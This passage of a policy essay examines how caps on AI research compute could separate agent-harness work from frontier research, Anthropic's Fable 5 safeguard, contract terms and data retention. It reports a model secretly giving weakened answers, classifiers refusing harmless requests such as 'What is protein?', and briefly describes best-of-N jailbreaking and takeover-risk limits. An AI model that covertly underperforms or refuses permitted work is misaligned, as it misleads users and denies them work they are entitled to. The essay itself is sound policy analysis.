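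Suppose a team changes its harness to repeat any command that timed out. Timeouts cause 4% of runs to fail, and judging from earlier records, a second try would probably rescue nine out of ten of those runs. The team expects a gain of 3.6 percentage points and measures roughly that in a test. The change is useful, but the team has learned almost nothing, so the change is routine development under the Frascati test.

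Now suppose the team wants three copies of the model to work on a job simultaneously and message one another. Nobody can calculate the result beforehand. In Brilliantov and colleagues' tests, a similar arrangement did much worse than a single long session. Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness also failed on the harder questions. A project that systematically works out when and why several copies help has a good claim to be research under the manual, even if the company plans to sell the result.

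An auditor could apply this test without asking about anyone's motives. Before a large batch of runs, the team would record what it expected and why, and the auditor would compare the forecast with the result. A company that calls a change routine should be able to predict its effect roughly. The number of runs wouldn't be enough to tell product work from research, because by Liu and Han's calculations even a few changed lines can take well over a thousand runs to check.

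However, the Frascati test would put the boundary for a cap in the wrong place. It depends on how much a project adds to knowledge, whereas a cap is meant to limit how fast AI systems become more capable. In Brilliantov and colleagues' experiments, the largest gain came from letting the model use files and run commands, a technique that is now standard and that any competent engineer could add. A company that trained a much larger model with a well-tested recipe could also argue that it had resolved little uncertainty, but hardly anyone would want to exclude such training from frontier research.

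Many countries give tax relief for research under similar tests, so companies usually have a reason to present routine work as research. Under a cap, they would have a reason to do the opposite. A company's claim that it knew the work would succeed is hard to disprove afterwards, so the forecast would have to come before the work.

### Doing without the line

If sorting product work from research is this difficult, a regulator might prefer a rule that doesn't depend on it. One option is to make companies publish any work they want to exempt, as the AI Futures Project proposes for safety research. A company that used the exempt computing for capability research would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose.

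The drawback is that people do less useful work when they have to publish it. The AI Futures Project expects companies to keep their best production code out of published safety experiments. It would therefore apply the publication requirement to about 5% of computing at first, and raise the share to perhaps 25% if the arrangement worked. It would also allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's architecture and let researchers appeal to the auditors for further redactions.

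The same rule would suit harness work less well. Much harness code is already public, and having to publish wouldn't deter a company that was happy to share its code anyway. If one company published a research harness that doubled its engineers' output, every other company, including those outside the cap, could also install it within days. The rule would remove the first company's private advantage but might speed up progress at the frontier as a whole.

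A second option is to count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield narrowed this simple definition to leave room for safety research and outside access. Combined with a cap, counting everything would waste a lot of hardware. If the company with 10 million GPU-hours could use only 15% of them for anything, 8.5 million would go unused.

The AI Futures Project's temporary pause is a less wasteful version. Companies could use computing power only to serve outside customers, so the auditor would only need to know whether a request came from outside. Safety research would lose its computing power too. The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap until there are rules that allow training to resume. It warns that companies might generate training data in advance, and it expects engineers to go on making models cheaper to run. Harness work would also continue, but more slowly,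 because engineers could no longer run ten thousand private tests. They could still edit the code, release it and see how customers got on.

The third option is to limit risk directly. Outside assessors with an employee's access to each company would estimate the danger from its operations over the coming period, and the government would set a maximum. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an illustration, a limit averaging roughly 1% per company per month for the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. A harness would count toward the limit to the extent that it made the company's agents more dangerous, whether or not the company called it a product. Tightening its agents' permissions could lower a company's estimated risk and allow it to do more within the limit.

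A risk limit relies heavily on judgment. The AI Futures Project sees some shortcomings in the third-party assessments that companies already allow. One risk report by METR, for example, gives none of the numerical estimates that a risk limit would need. Companies would pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could use an assessment to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a computing limit that applies equally to everyone. A risk limit also wouldn't entirely remove the need to tell product work from research. The AI Futures Project notes that auditors enforcing it would still have to identify the sessions in which AI was automating AI research.

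## What follows for access to models

Anthropic already looks for customer sessions in which AI is helping to build AI, though not to limit its own research. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added a safeguard against requests for help with "frontier LLM development". The first version secretly made Fable's answers worse. After two days of complaints, Anthropic replaced it with a visible switch to a weaker model. Anthropic has published examples of the work the safeguard covers but no full definition, so people who build harnesses have to infer whether it covers their work.

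### From hidden weakening to a visible switch

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. Fable is open to everyone but has extra classifiers that look for risky requests. Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, named three areas the classifiers cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying Fable by training another model on its outputs). If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer it and the user would see a notice.

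Anthropic described the fourth area on page 13 of the 319-page system card, its document on the new model's tests and risks. It has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026) quotes the original. The examples given were "building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, or ML accelerator design". A pretraining pipeline prepares and feeds in the data for a model's first large training run. Distributed training infrastructure spreads a run over many chips, and a machine-learning (ML) accelerator is a specialised AI chip. Fable would still answer such requests, but less effectively, and Anthropic wouldn't tell the user. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes its prediction that the safeguard would otherwise barely change the model's behaviour.

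Anthropic listed three ways to weaken the answers: altering the prompt, adding a "steering vector" to the model's internal activity as it runs, and using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. The first two don't change the weights. If altering a prompt can make a fixed model worse at AI research, a better harness can presumably make it better, as the whole-system view holds.

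The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still gives the reason for the restriction. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a contract mainly restrains companies that intend to honour it. Anthropic wanted a measure that would also restrain companies that don't.

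Anthropic kept the safeguard hidden so that it could release Fable sooner. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), it explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. A hidden one can have a narrower target and cause few false positives. Anthropic called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The 0.03% estimate therefore describes the abandoned version and may be too low for the visible one.

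The current rule appears in Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

| | Original, 9 June | Revised system card, 11 June | Current help page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design | The same | Distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design, kernels for certain non-standard chips |
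| What happens in Anthropic's apps | Fable gives a weakened answer | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Does the user know? | No | Yes | Yes |

(A kernel, in this sense, is a small program that makes a chip carry out one kind of calculation efficiently.)

In Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Developers who use Fable through the API, the interface that lets other software call the model, get no automatic switch. Unless they have set up a fallback, their software receives a reason for the refusal instead of an answer.

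The later system cards add little. The opening of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the extra safeguards as protection in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) names the same two fields.

### Harness work and the published examples

None of Anthropic's examples is a harness, and none resembles asking Fable to add a search tool to a coding agent or to shorten test output. The revised card adds that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". A start-up building an ordinary agent harness can reasonably expect to keep access to Fable.

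Anthropic's examples don't follow the weights-only view either. They include chip design and kernel writing, which change no weights, and leave out fine-tuning, which changes weights even in a small model. The common feature seems to be that organisations need this work mostly when they train or run very large models. That is closer to the view that computing power and destination determine what counts as frontier research.

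The list does not establish that Anthropic thinks harness work adds little to capabilities. The words "such as" mean the list may not be complete, and nobody outside the company can inspect the classifier. Anthropic also has a commercial reason not to block harness work, since many of its customers build agents. Finally, a classifier can only block what it can recognise. A request to speed up communication between ten thousand training chips is fairly easy to recognise, but a request to make an agent retry failed commands looks the same whether it comes from a bank, a game studio or a rival AI company.

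A research harness could still trigger the safeguard when somebody uses it, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory. Suppose a developer asks Fable to write the control loop for an agent that runs training experiments. Fable does, since the loop is ordinary code. Later, the agent is running on Fable and opens a file of distributed training code. A classifier flags the file, and Opus takes over or, if there is no fallback, the run stops. The developer therefore can't rely on Fable to run the agent, even though Fable helped build it.

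This also complicates harness testing, because if some runs fall back to Opus, the score no longer measures how the harness performs with one fixed model. The effect can be as large as the differences testers are looking for. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic measured 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5, and it attributes gaps of this kind to Fable's safeguards. Cybersecurity checks probably account for most of that gap, since command-line tasks have little to do with chip design. When fallbacks are visible, testers can at least count the affected runs. Under the original policy, they could not have known whether a low score came from the harness or from a weakened model.

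The other safeguards may trouble harness builders more than the one on frontier development. When one user asked Fable how to build a harness for classifying bugs, the cybersecurity check moved the conversation to Opus, but Fable answered the same question in a new conversation. The biology check was even cruder at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered it in June.

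### Safety or competition

The critics agreed that the secrecy was wrong but disagreed about how to fix it. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, accepted that Anthropic was within its rights to restrict its models. But he objected that a model that gets worse without notifying its user is itself misaligned, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for biology. Anthropic then switched to one. Lambert gave the company credit for the quick change but thought it had not fully repaired trust. More broadly, he argued that researchers outside the leading companies help the public understand AI, which he considers essential to its safety, and complained that he couldn't trust the best model to help with that work.

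Simon Willison, a software developer, wanted more. He welcomed the visible switch but thought Anthropic should have dropped the whole category of refusals.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worried that the policy had damaged AI safety as a cause. In a post that Goldman quotes, he wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy greatly strengthened the argument that safety is hype used to justify monopoly. Anthropic made that argument easier to believe by calling the original measures "competitive use safeguards" in a section of its system card.

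Visibility does least to answer the objection from Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI. He objected that Anthropic lets its own staff use its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier keeps advancing and the gap between Anthropic and the rest widens. The advantage may be large. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated that AI research inside Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would, and possibly up to three times. By contrast, the deployment lag in SB 27 would hold back the developer but not its customers.

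In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app, worried about ordinary companies. He trained his own model to rank search results, and he fine-tunes CLIP, a system for matching images and text that was a frontier research project five years earlier. If Fable gave him a bad answer about a training problem, he wouldn't know whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened it. The visible switch solves that problem but doesn't give him the clear line he also asked for. Still, nothing in Anthropic's examples suggests that a travel app's ranking model is a target.

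Anthropic argues that a general release of Fable without the restriction would have given its research abilities to developers with weaker protections, and that blocking a few specialised tasks leaves almost everyone else unaffected. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends the restriction but not the decision to hide it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models, even if its motives are partly competitive. He considers hiding the restriction a serious mistake, which the company fixed within 48 hours.

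A safety rule can be useful even if the company behind it has mixed motives, but this one fits its stated reason poorly. The classifier is triggered by the task, regardless of the developer's safeguards, so a company with excellent protections is switched to Opus just like one with none. In biology and cybersecurity, organisations can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's verification programmes. A similar programme for AI developers, with access depending on their safeguards, would fit Anthropic's argument much better. It would also require Anthropic to judge its competitors, who might prefer an outside body to do that.

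### Contracts against competing use

Anthropic's terms of service set a different limit, which is broader for harness makers. The consumer terms forbid customers to use Anthropic's services to develop competing products or services, including to develop or train AI models. The business terms contain a similar ban. Read literally, the clause bars a start-up from using Claude to write a coding agent that competes with Claude Code, even if the start-up never trains a model. The classifier would not detect this use.

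OpenAI and Google have worded their restrictions more narrowly. OpenAI's terms have long barred customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Google's terms for the Gemini API bar customers from using the service to do so. Both companies offer coding agents, but these clauses concern models. A start-up that builds a rival to Codex without changing any model's weights is therefore less likely to breach OpenAI's terms than one that builds a similar rival to Claude Code is to breach Anthropic's.

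That changes if the start-up moves on to harness distillation. Ye and colleagues trained their small model on corrections from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An academic experiment of that size hardly threatens OpenAI's business, but a company that sold a coding model trained the same way would have to ask whether it had used OpenAI's outputs to develop a competitor. The start-up's earlier work on harnesses would not raise that question.

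A contract and a classifier can therefore give different results for the same customer. A university group designing a new AI chip may lose Fable for much of its work, even though it competes with nobody. A company that competes directly with Anthropic by selling a popular coding harness may never trigger a switch.

The contracts' effect depends on enforcement. Cursor trains its own models and has long offered Claude inside its coding agent, which competes with Claude Code, so Anthropic evidently doesn't refuse every customer that builds a competing harness. This helps Cursor, but it leaves smaller harness makers dependent on Anthropic's goodwill, because a provider can start to enforce a clause it has ignored for years.

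### Third-party harnesses on subscription plans

Anthropic has also restricted harnesses directly, for reasons that have little to do with research. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly price for Claude up to a usage limit, while an API customer pays for every token. Some makers of other harnesses had let users sign in with their Claude subscriptions by disguising the software as Claude Code. Anthropic began to block this in January 2026. From 4 April, subscribers had to pay separately to use Claude in third-party harnesses such as OpenClaw. Anthropic said that it hadn't designed its subscriptions for the way people used these tools, and that it had to manage its capacity.

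Under these restrictions, a person can ask the same model to do the same job and pay differently depending on the harness, whether the job is designing a chip or planning a holiday. The restrictions protect Anthropic's computing budget and, intentionally or not, also favour Claude Code over its competitors.

For someone developing a harness, price can limit access as effectively as a classifier. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A long agent job might use 2 million input tokens, mostly resent history, and 50,000 output tokens:

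cost per run = (2 × $8) + (0.05 × $40) = $18

Liu and Han's figures imply that checking one modest improvement takes 1,780 runs, which would then cost about $32,000. Discounts for repeated text would lower this considerably, and many tests could use a cheaper model. Usage limits would have prevented a flat-price subscription from covering testing on that scale. The April change mainly affected hobbyists and small projects, along with the customers who might have tried their harnesses at no extra cost.

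None of this means that Anthropic considers harness work frontier research. But a government that wants to know whether outsiders can build and study agents needs to look at prices and sign-in rules as well as the definition of research.

### Who would lose access under a broader definition

Even a narrow rule affects people outside its target, because so few of Fable's requests involve frontier development. Suppose 300 out of every million do, in line with Anthropic's estimate for the original safeguard. A classifier that catches all 300 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would produce about 1,000 false alarms. More than three quarters of the requests it switches to Opus would then have nothing to do with frontier development. As of September 2026, Anthropic says this classifier is among those with its lowest false-positive rates, but gives no figures.

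Suppose the rule also covered work on general agent harnesses, and that such work made up 3% of requests. The same classifier would correctly flag 30,000 requests in a million and wrongly flag about 970. It would look far more accurate, because only 3% of its flags would be mistaken, but a hundred times as many people would correctly lose access to Fable under the rule. A small share of mistaken flags therefore doesn't show that a definition is sensible.

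The next table shows who would keep Fable if the classifier made no mistakes. The last two columns each add one kind of work to the current examples.

| Customer | Present examples | Plus all training of models | Plus work on general harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company building distributed training software | Switched to Opus | Switched to Opus | Switched to Opus |
| Travel app fine-tuning a ranking model | Keeps Fable | Switched to Opus | Keeps Fable |
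| Start-up writing a general coding harness | Keeps Fable | Keeps Fable | Switched to Opus |
| Safety tester improving a harness for elicitation | Keeps Fable | Keeps Fable, unless the tester also tunes the model | Switched to Opus |
| Online shop adjusting its returns agent | Keeps Fable | Keeps Fable | Keeps Fable |

The safety tester's case is the most worrying. If testers had to improve their harnesses with an older model, they would be more likely to underestimate what new models can do. Anthropic could exempt them by name, but it would then need another verification programme, and independent testers would need approval from a company whose models they test.

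A provider can also quickly change which requests its model blocks. In August, Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests to Fable by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), though it still blocks work in fields such as virology and toxicology. It could tighten the restrictions just as quickly. A harness start-up that depends on one provider's model has no say in either change, and under Anthropic's terms for Fable it must also accept the storage of its prompts and outputs for 30 days.

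Mistakes do more harm in a rule about access than in a cap on a company's own research. Wrongly counting a harmless project towards a cap uses up a little of a large company's research allowance, but wrongly classifying a start-up's harness as frontier research could deprive the start-up of the model its product runs on. Westover and Sheffield's broad definition comes with an exception for outside access. A provider would undo that exception if it copied the definition into its rules for customers. Anthropic could count its own tests of Claude Code as capability research and still let a start-up use Fable to build a rival.

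## What follows for usage data

A start-up that runs its harness on Fable normally has to let Anthropic keep its prompts and outputs for 30 days. A chatbot's records are mostly questions and answers, but an agent's also include the files the harness opens and the results of the commands it runs, because the harness sends both to the model. Anthropic keeps the records to look for misuse, but an engineer could use them to improve a harness, and a researcher could use them to train a model. If harness work counts as capability research, reading customers' sessions to improve a harness arguably counts too.

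### What a session leaves behind

Blackbox's *Zero Data Retention*, a coding-tool maker's account of its own policy, lists the contents of a request as prompts, responses, the model's reasoning, and tool inputs and outputs. In the auth.ts job, that would include the text of auth.ts and its tests, the three failures and the correction. If the user rejected a first attempt and typed "leave the login function alone", the record would include that too. Corrections are especially valuable because they show what the agent did wrong and what the person wanted.

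Several companies may hold copies of a customer's usage data. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, warns that model providers often keep separate logs for detecting abuse, typically for 30 days, even when the customer has set the model's own retention to zero. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* says that OpenAI has different rules for stored conversations, files and evaluations, and that outside tools follow their owners' policies. *Zero data retention AI sandboxes*, advice to buyers from the vendor Blaxel, says that zero-retention promises also often leave out execution logs and snapshots of a machine's memory. A customer can therefore have a zero-retention agreement with the model provider while the harness maker keeps a full record.

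Suppose a harness maker has 4,000 sessions, and in 600 of them the agent edited a file before reading its tests. Software looking for misuse would ignore this and search for things like stolen passwords. An engineer would see a pattern, add an instruction to read the tests first, and no longer need the sessions. A researcher could pick out the sessions in which the user corrected the agent and fine-tune a model on the corrected versions. This wouldn't take many examples, since Ye and colleagues nearly doubled a small model's success rate with 1,269 corrected records.

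### Promises not to train

The best-known promises to business customers are about training. Anthropic writes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission". OpenAI similarly writes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that enterprise data is "not used to train our models unless customers explicitly opt-in".

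An engineer who reads 600 sessions and adds a line to the instructions has not trained anything. Anthropic drew this distinction in its notes for users when it released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. It said it could use transcripts that people sent as feedback to fix bugs and improve the product, but would not train generative models on them.

Contracts vary in which uses of customer data they restrict. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms barred it from training models on customers' content. OpenAI's 2023 business terms went further and also barred it from using that content to develop or improve its services, which would cover a harness. Under Cursor's 2025 data policy, if a user turned privacy mode off, the company could use prompts, code and editing actions both to improve its features and to train its models. LiveKit, whose customers reach outside AI models through its service,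 requires the providers of those models to promise "no retention, no logging, no training, no improvement". The separate mention of improvement suggests that a ban on training doesn't already cover it.

A clause that covers only model training doesn't prove that a company mines its customers' sessions for harness ideas. Confidentiality clauses and data-processing agreements may still forbid that. But a customer that wants to keep its work out of the next version of an agent, as well as the next model, should ask for a promise that covers both.

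Even a company that stores no text can learn something from how customers use its product. For example, Blackbox keeps the usage metadata it needs for billing. With such records, a harness maker could give half its customers a new version and compare the bills. If a typical job took 14 calls to the model with the old version and 11 with the new, the engineers would know that the change saved computing power, but not whether the code was any good.

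### Changing the purpose of a log in Europe

European data protection law adds a limit that applies regardless of a contract's wording. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must collect personal data for a specified purpose and may not later use it in a way incompatible with that purpose. Coding sessions often contain personal data, such as email addresses in a project's history or customers' names in a test database.

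"Product improvement" may be too vague to count as a purpose. In 2013 the EU's data protection regulators advised that a phrase like "improving users' experience" is usually not specific enough without more detail. Their joint opinion predates the GDPR but interprets the same principle. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which applies a very similar law, took the position in 2024 that developing a generative AI model and developing an application based on that model are different purposes. A harness is part of an application, so on this reading a company that collected logs to improve its harness would need a separate justification for training a model on them.

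When the user is a business, the harness maker usually handles personal data on that business's behalf and can't decide on its own to use the data for new purposes. January 2022 guidance from France's regulator, the CNIL, allows a supplier in this position to reuse the data for its own purposes, such as improving its product, only if the customer gives written permission. The customer must first check that the particular reuse is compatible with the reason it collected the data, so it can't give blanket permission in advance.

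The GDPR lists what to consider in such a check: the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which the company collected the data, its sensitivity, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. On these points, fixing a fault in the harness for the same customers will usually be easier to justify than training a model for general sale. The finished fix, a line about reading tests first, contains nobody's name, while a model may memorise names. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, concluded in December 2024 that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and have to examine each case.

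The GDPR protects people and doesn't regulate the pace of AI research. If a harness maker properly removed the personal data from its logs, the GDPR would no longer restrict training on them, however much the model learned. But the GDPR does require most companies to keep a written record of their purposes for processing personal data. An auditor who found that the recorded purpose for a set of logs had changed from "harness debugging" in August to "model training" in November would have evidence of the logs' intended use that the harness code doesn't provide.

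### Thirty days of records

All of these uses require somebody to keep the text. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began requiring 30 days' storage of prompts and outputs for its most capable models, on every platform that offers them. The rule has applied since 9 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Nothing changed for consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored those sessions. Organisations with zero data retention had to switch storage on if they wanted the new models.

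Anthropic stores the text because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through, and each looks like a single odd prompt. Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can see it in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and every access goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

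In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic wrote that the rule posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt it too, but was essential for catching sophisticated attacks. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, as did the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests and didn't want to expose its private questions. Anyone who tests harnesses on secret tasks has the same worry, since a comparison is only fair while the tasks stay unseen.

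OpenAI took the opposite course on 19 August. It said it would go on offering zero data retention to eligible business customers and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests, while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the text itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the software finds a problem, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI learns only its category and severity. (Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them.)

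Anthropic followed about two weeks later with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covered alongside the release of Fable 5.1. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including large banks whose rules tightly restrict who may see certain documents. These customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends any alerts to the customer's security staff. The system reached public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the alerts contain no prompts or responses and that nobody uses the data to train models or classifiers.

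| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who can read it | What happens after an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for its most capable models | With Anthropic or the cloud company, for 30 days | Automated systems, and approved reviewers in limited cases | Reviewers may examine the text |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | Automated systems and the customer's staff | The customer investigates |
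| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | On the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | Automated systems and the customer's staff | OpenAI sees a category and severity, and the customer investigates |

Until the new system is ready for them, eligible organisations can use Fable with zero data retention for internal business applications. Anthropic calls this arrangement temporary and can withdraw it.

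Both companies adopted these rules to detect misuse, and neither set of rules depends on whether the customer does AI research. Anthropic's rules apply to the models on its *Covered Models* list, which in November 2026 included every version of Fable and Mythos from 5 to 5.2. A law firm that summarises contracts with Fable 5.2 therefore leaves 30 days of records by default, while a rival AI company that has zero data retention and uses Claude Opus 5 to write training code leaves none.

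### Requests that an auditor can't read

If nobody stored the text of a request, an auditor can't read it to decide whether the request served AI research. This makes it hard to sort a company's computing by purpose.

The log that Dean and Larsen propose would omit transcripts for customers with zero data retention, but still record details such as the account and the amount of text. They make the same exception for a company's internal use of its models, which is harder to justify. A bank may have a legal duty to keep its prompts private, but an AI company under a research cap has no comparable reason to hide its engineers' prompts from its auditor. A stricter log would include transcripts of internal use.

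For most customer traffic, the auditor doesn't need the missing text. Dean and Larsen count the computing as serving customers, whatever the customers use it for, so it doesn't matter whether a request concerned a tax return or a training run. But the auditor does need to know that the customer is really a customer. Lifland warns that a model serving outsiders could do AI research whose results then return to the company. Suppose an AI company pays a small contractor to develop a research harness using its newest model, under zero data retention. The log would show an ordinary paying account, and the company would receive the finished harness as a folder of code.

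An auditor could respond by treating all unreadable traffic as research. That would follow the preference of Westover and Sheffield for wrongly including work over wrongly excluding it, though not their wish to protect outside access. It would also be very expensive. Take the company that uses 10 million GPU-hours in two weeks and spends 51% of them on customers, as in Dean and Larsen's example with pacing. If 30% of that customer traffic came under zero data retention, it would amount to

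10 million × 0.51 × 0.30 = 1.53 million GPU-hours

A 15% cap allows only 1.5 million GPU-hours for capability research. The unreadable traffic would use all of those hours before the company had trained anything, so the company would have a strong reason to stop offering zero data retention.

It makes more sense to presume that such traffic is customer service and concentrate on the accounts. An auditor could check who pays for the largest ones, whether the AI company funds or owns them, and what the company receives in return. This would probably catch a contractor that used 50,000 GPU-hours but could miss one that used 500, which might be enough to develop a good harness.

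The provider could also classify each request while the model is answering it, save a label such as "writing experiment code", and discard the text. Anthropic's real-time safety classifiers already check requests under zero data retention, so a research label would extend existing practice. But nobody could check a doubtful label afterwards. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a partial remedy. Special hardware can sign a certificate of exactly which code is running on the machine that reads a prompt, and an auditor can later compare the certificate with the published code. The auditor would then know that the provider had used the agreed classifier, but not that its labels were correct.

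Other designs rely less on a company's own labels. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes capturing evidence from the network and having companies commit to records in advance. Inspectors would then examine a random sample in sealed environments and could check whether a company was running only approved models and scaffolds. This check is unusual among such proposals and would be especially useful for harnesses. But inspectors need records to sample, so a customer with zero data retention would have to accept some storage.

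Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a method that doesn't require reading requests. It would group chips into small units with just enough memory and network capacity to serve a model of a given size, so that nobody could secretly use them to train a larger one. That could work for training, but it couldn't distinguish ten thousand private harness tests from use by ten thousand paying customers, because both consist of running a finished model.

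Software already reads the records that customers hold, so a regulator could ask to run a research classifier over them. But the banks agreed to monitoring for cyberattacks and stolen passwords, and measuring the pace of AI research would be a new purpose. In the United States there may also be constitutional obstacles. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines the First and Fourth Amendment problems that arise when a government compels access to encrypted user data through computing providers.

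### Counting the sessions that a company learns from

Zero data retention makes one of the auditor's questions easier to answer. If a company discards a session in August, it can't decide in October to train on it, so the auditor needs to verify only that the text is gone.

Companies have begun to sell that assurance. *Vercel adds audited ZDR label for AI model providers* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a label that a provider receives only after an independent security firm has examined its code and infrastructure, tested how it handles live traffic and published the findings. Three providers had started their audits by late November. One reason not to rely on promises alone is a campaign, recounted by Miller, in which the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets into prompts, sent them to AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. Someone tried to use the secrets, and OpenRouter,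 a service that passes requests to many providers, disconnected three providers.

In Dean and Larsen's example without pacing, the company trains on about a tenth of customer use, so that tenth counts towards the capabilities total. Much of it could come from consumers, since the main promises not to train on customer data are made to businesses. In autumn 2025, for instance, Anthropic began asking people on its consumer plans, including Claude Code users, whether it could train on their sessions, and set a five-year storage period for those who agreed.

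Dean and Larsen's wording is less clear about a session that only improves the harness. Their definition covers training and anything "similar", but the log field records only whether the session feeds into training. An engineer could truthfully enter "no" for the 600 sessions in which an agent edited too early. Someone who holds the whole-system view would say that those sessions still fed back into capabilities.

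However, counting every such session would produce absurd results. A company that monitors failures across its whole service learns a little from every session, so all its customer use would count. In the example with pacing, that use takes 5.1 million GPU-hours, more than three times the allowance. A company is also much less likely to serve customers mainly to collect data for its harness than to collect training data, because engineers can learn most of what they need from a few hundred failures. It would be better to leave the sessions under customer service, unless the company later trains on them, and count the computing it uses to analyse them and test the new harness.
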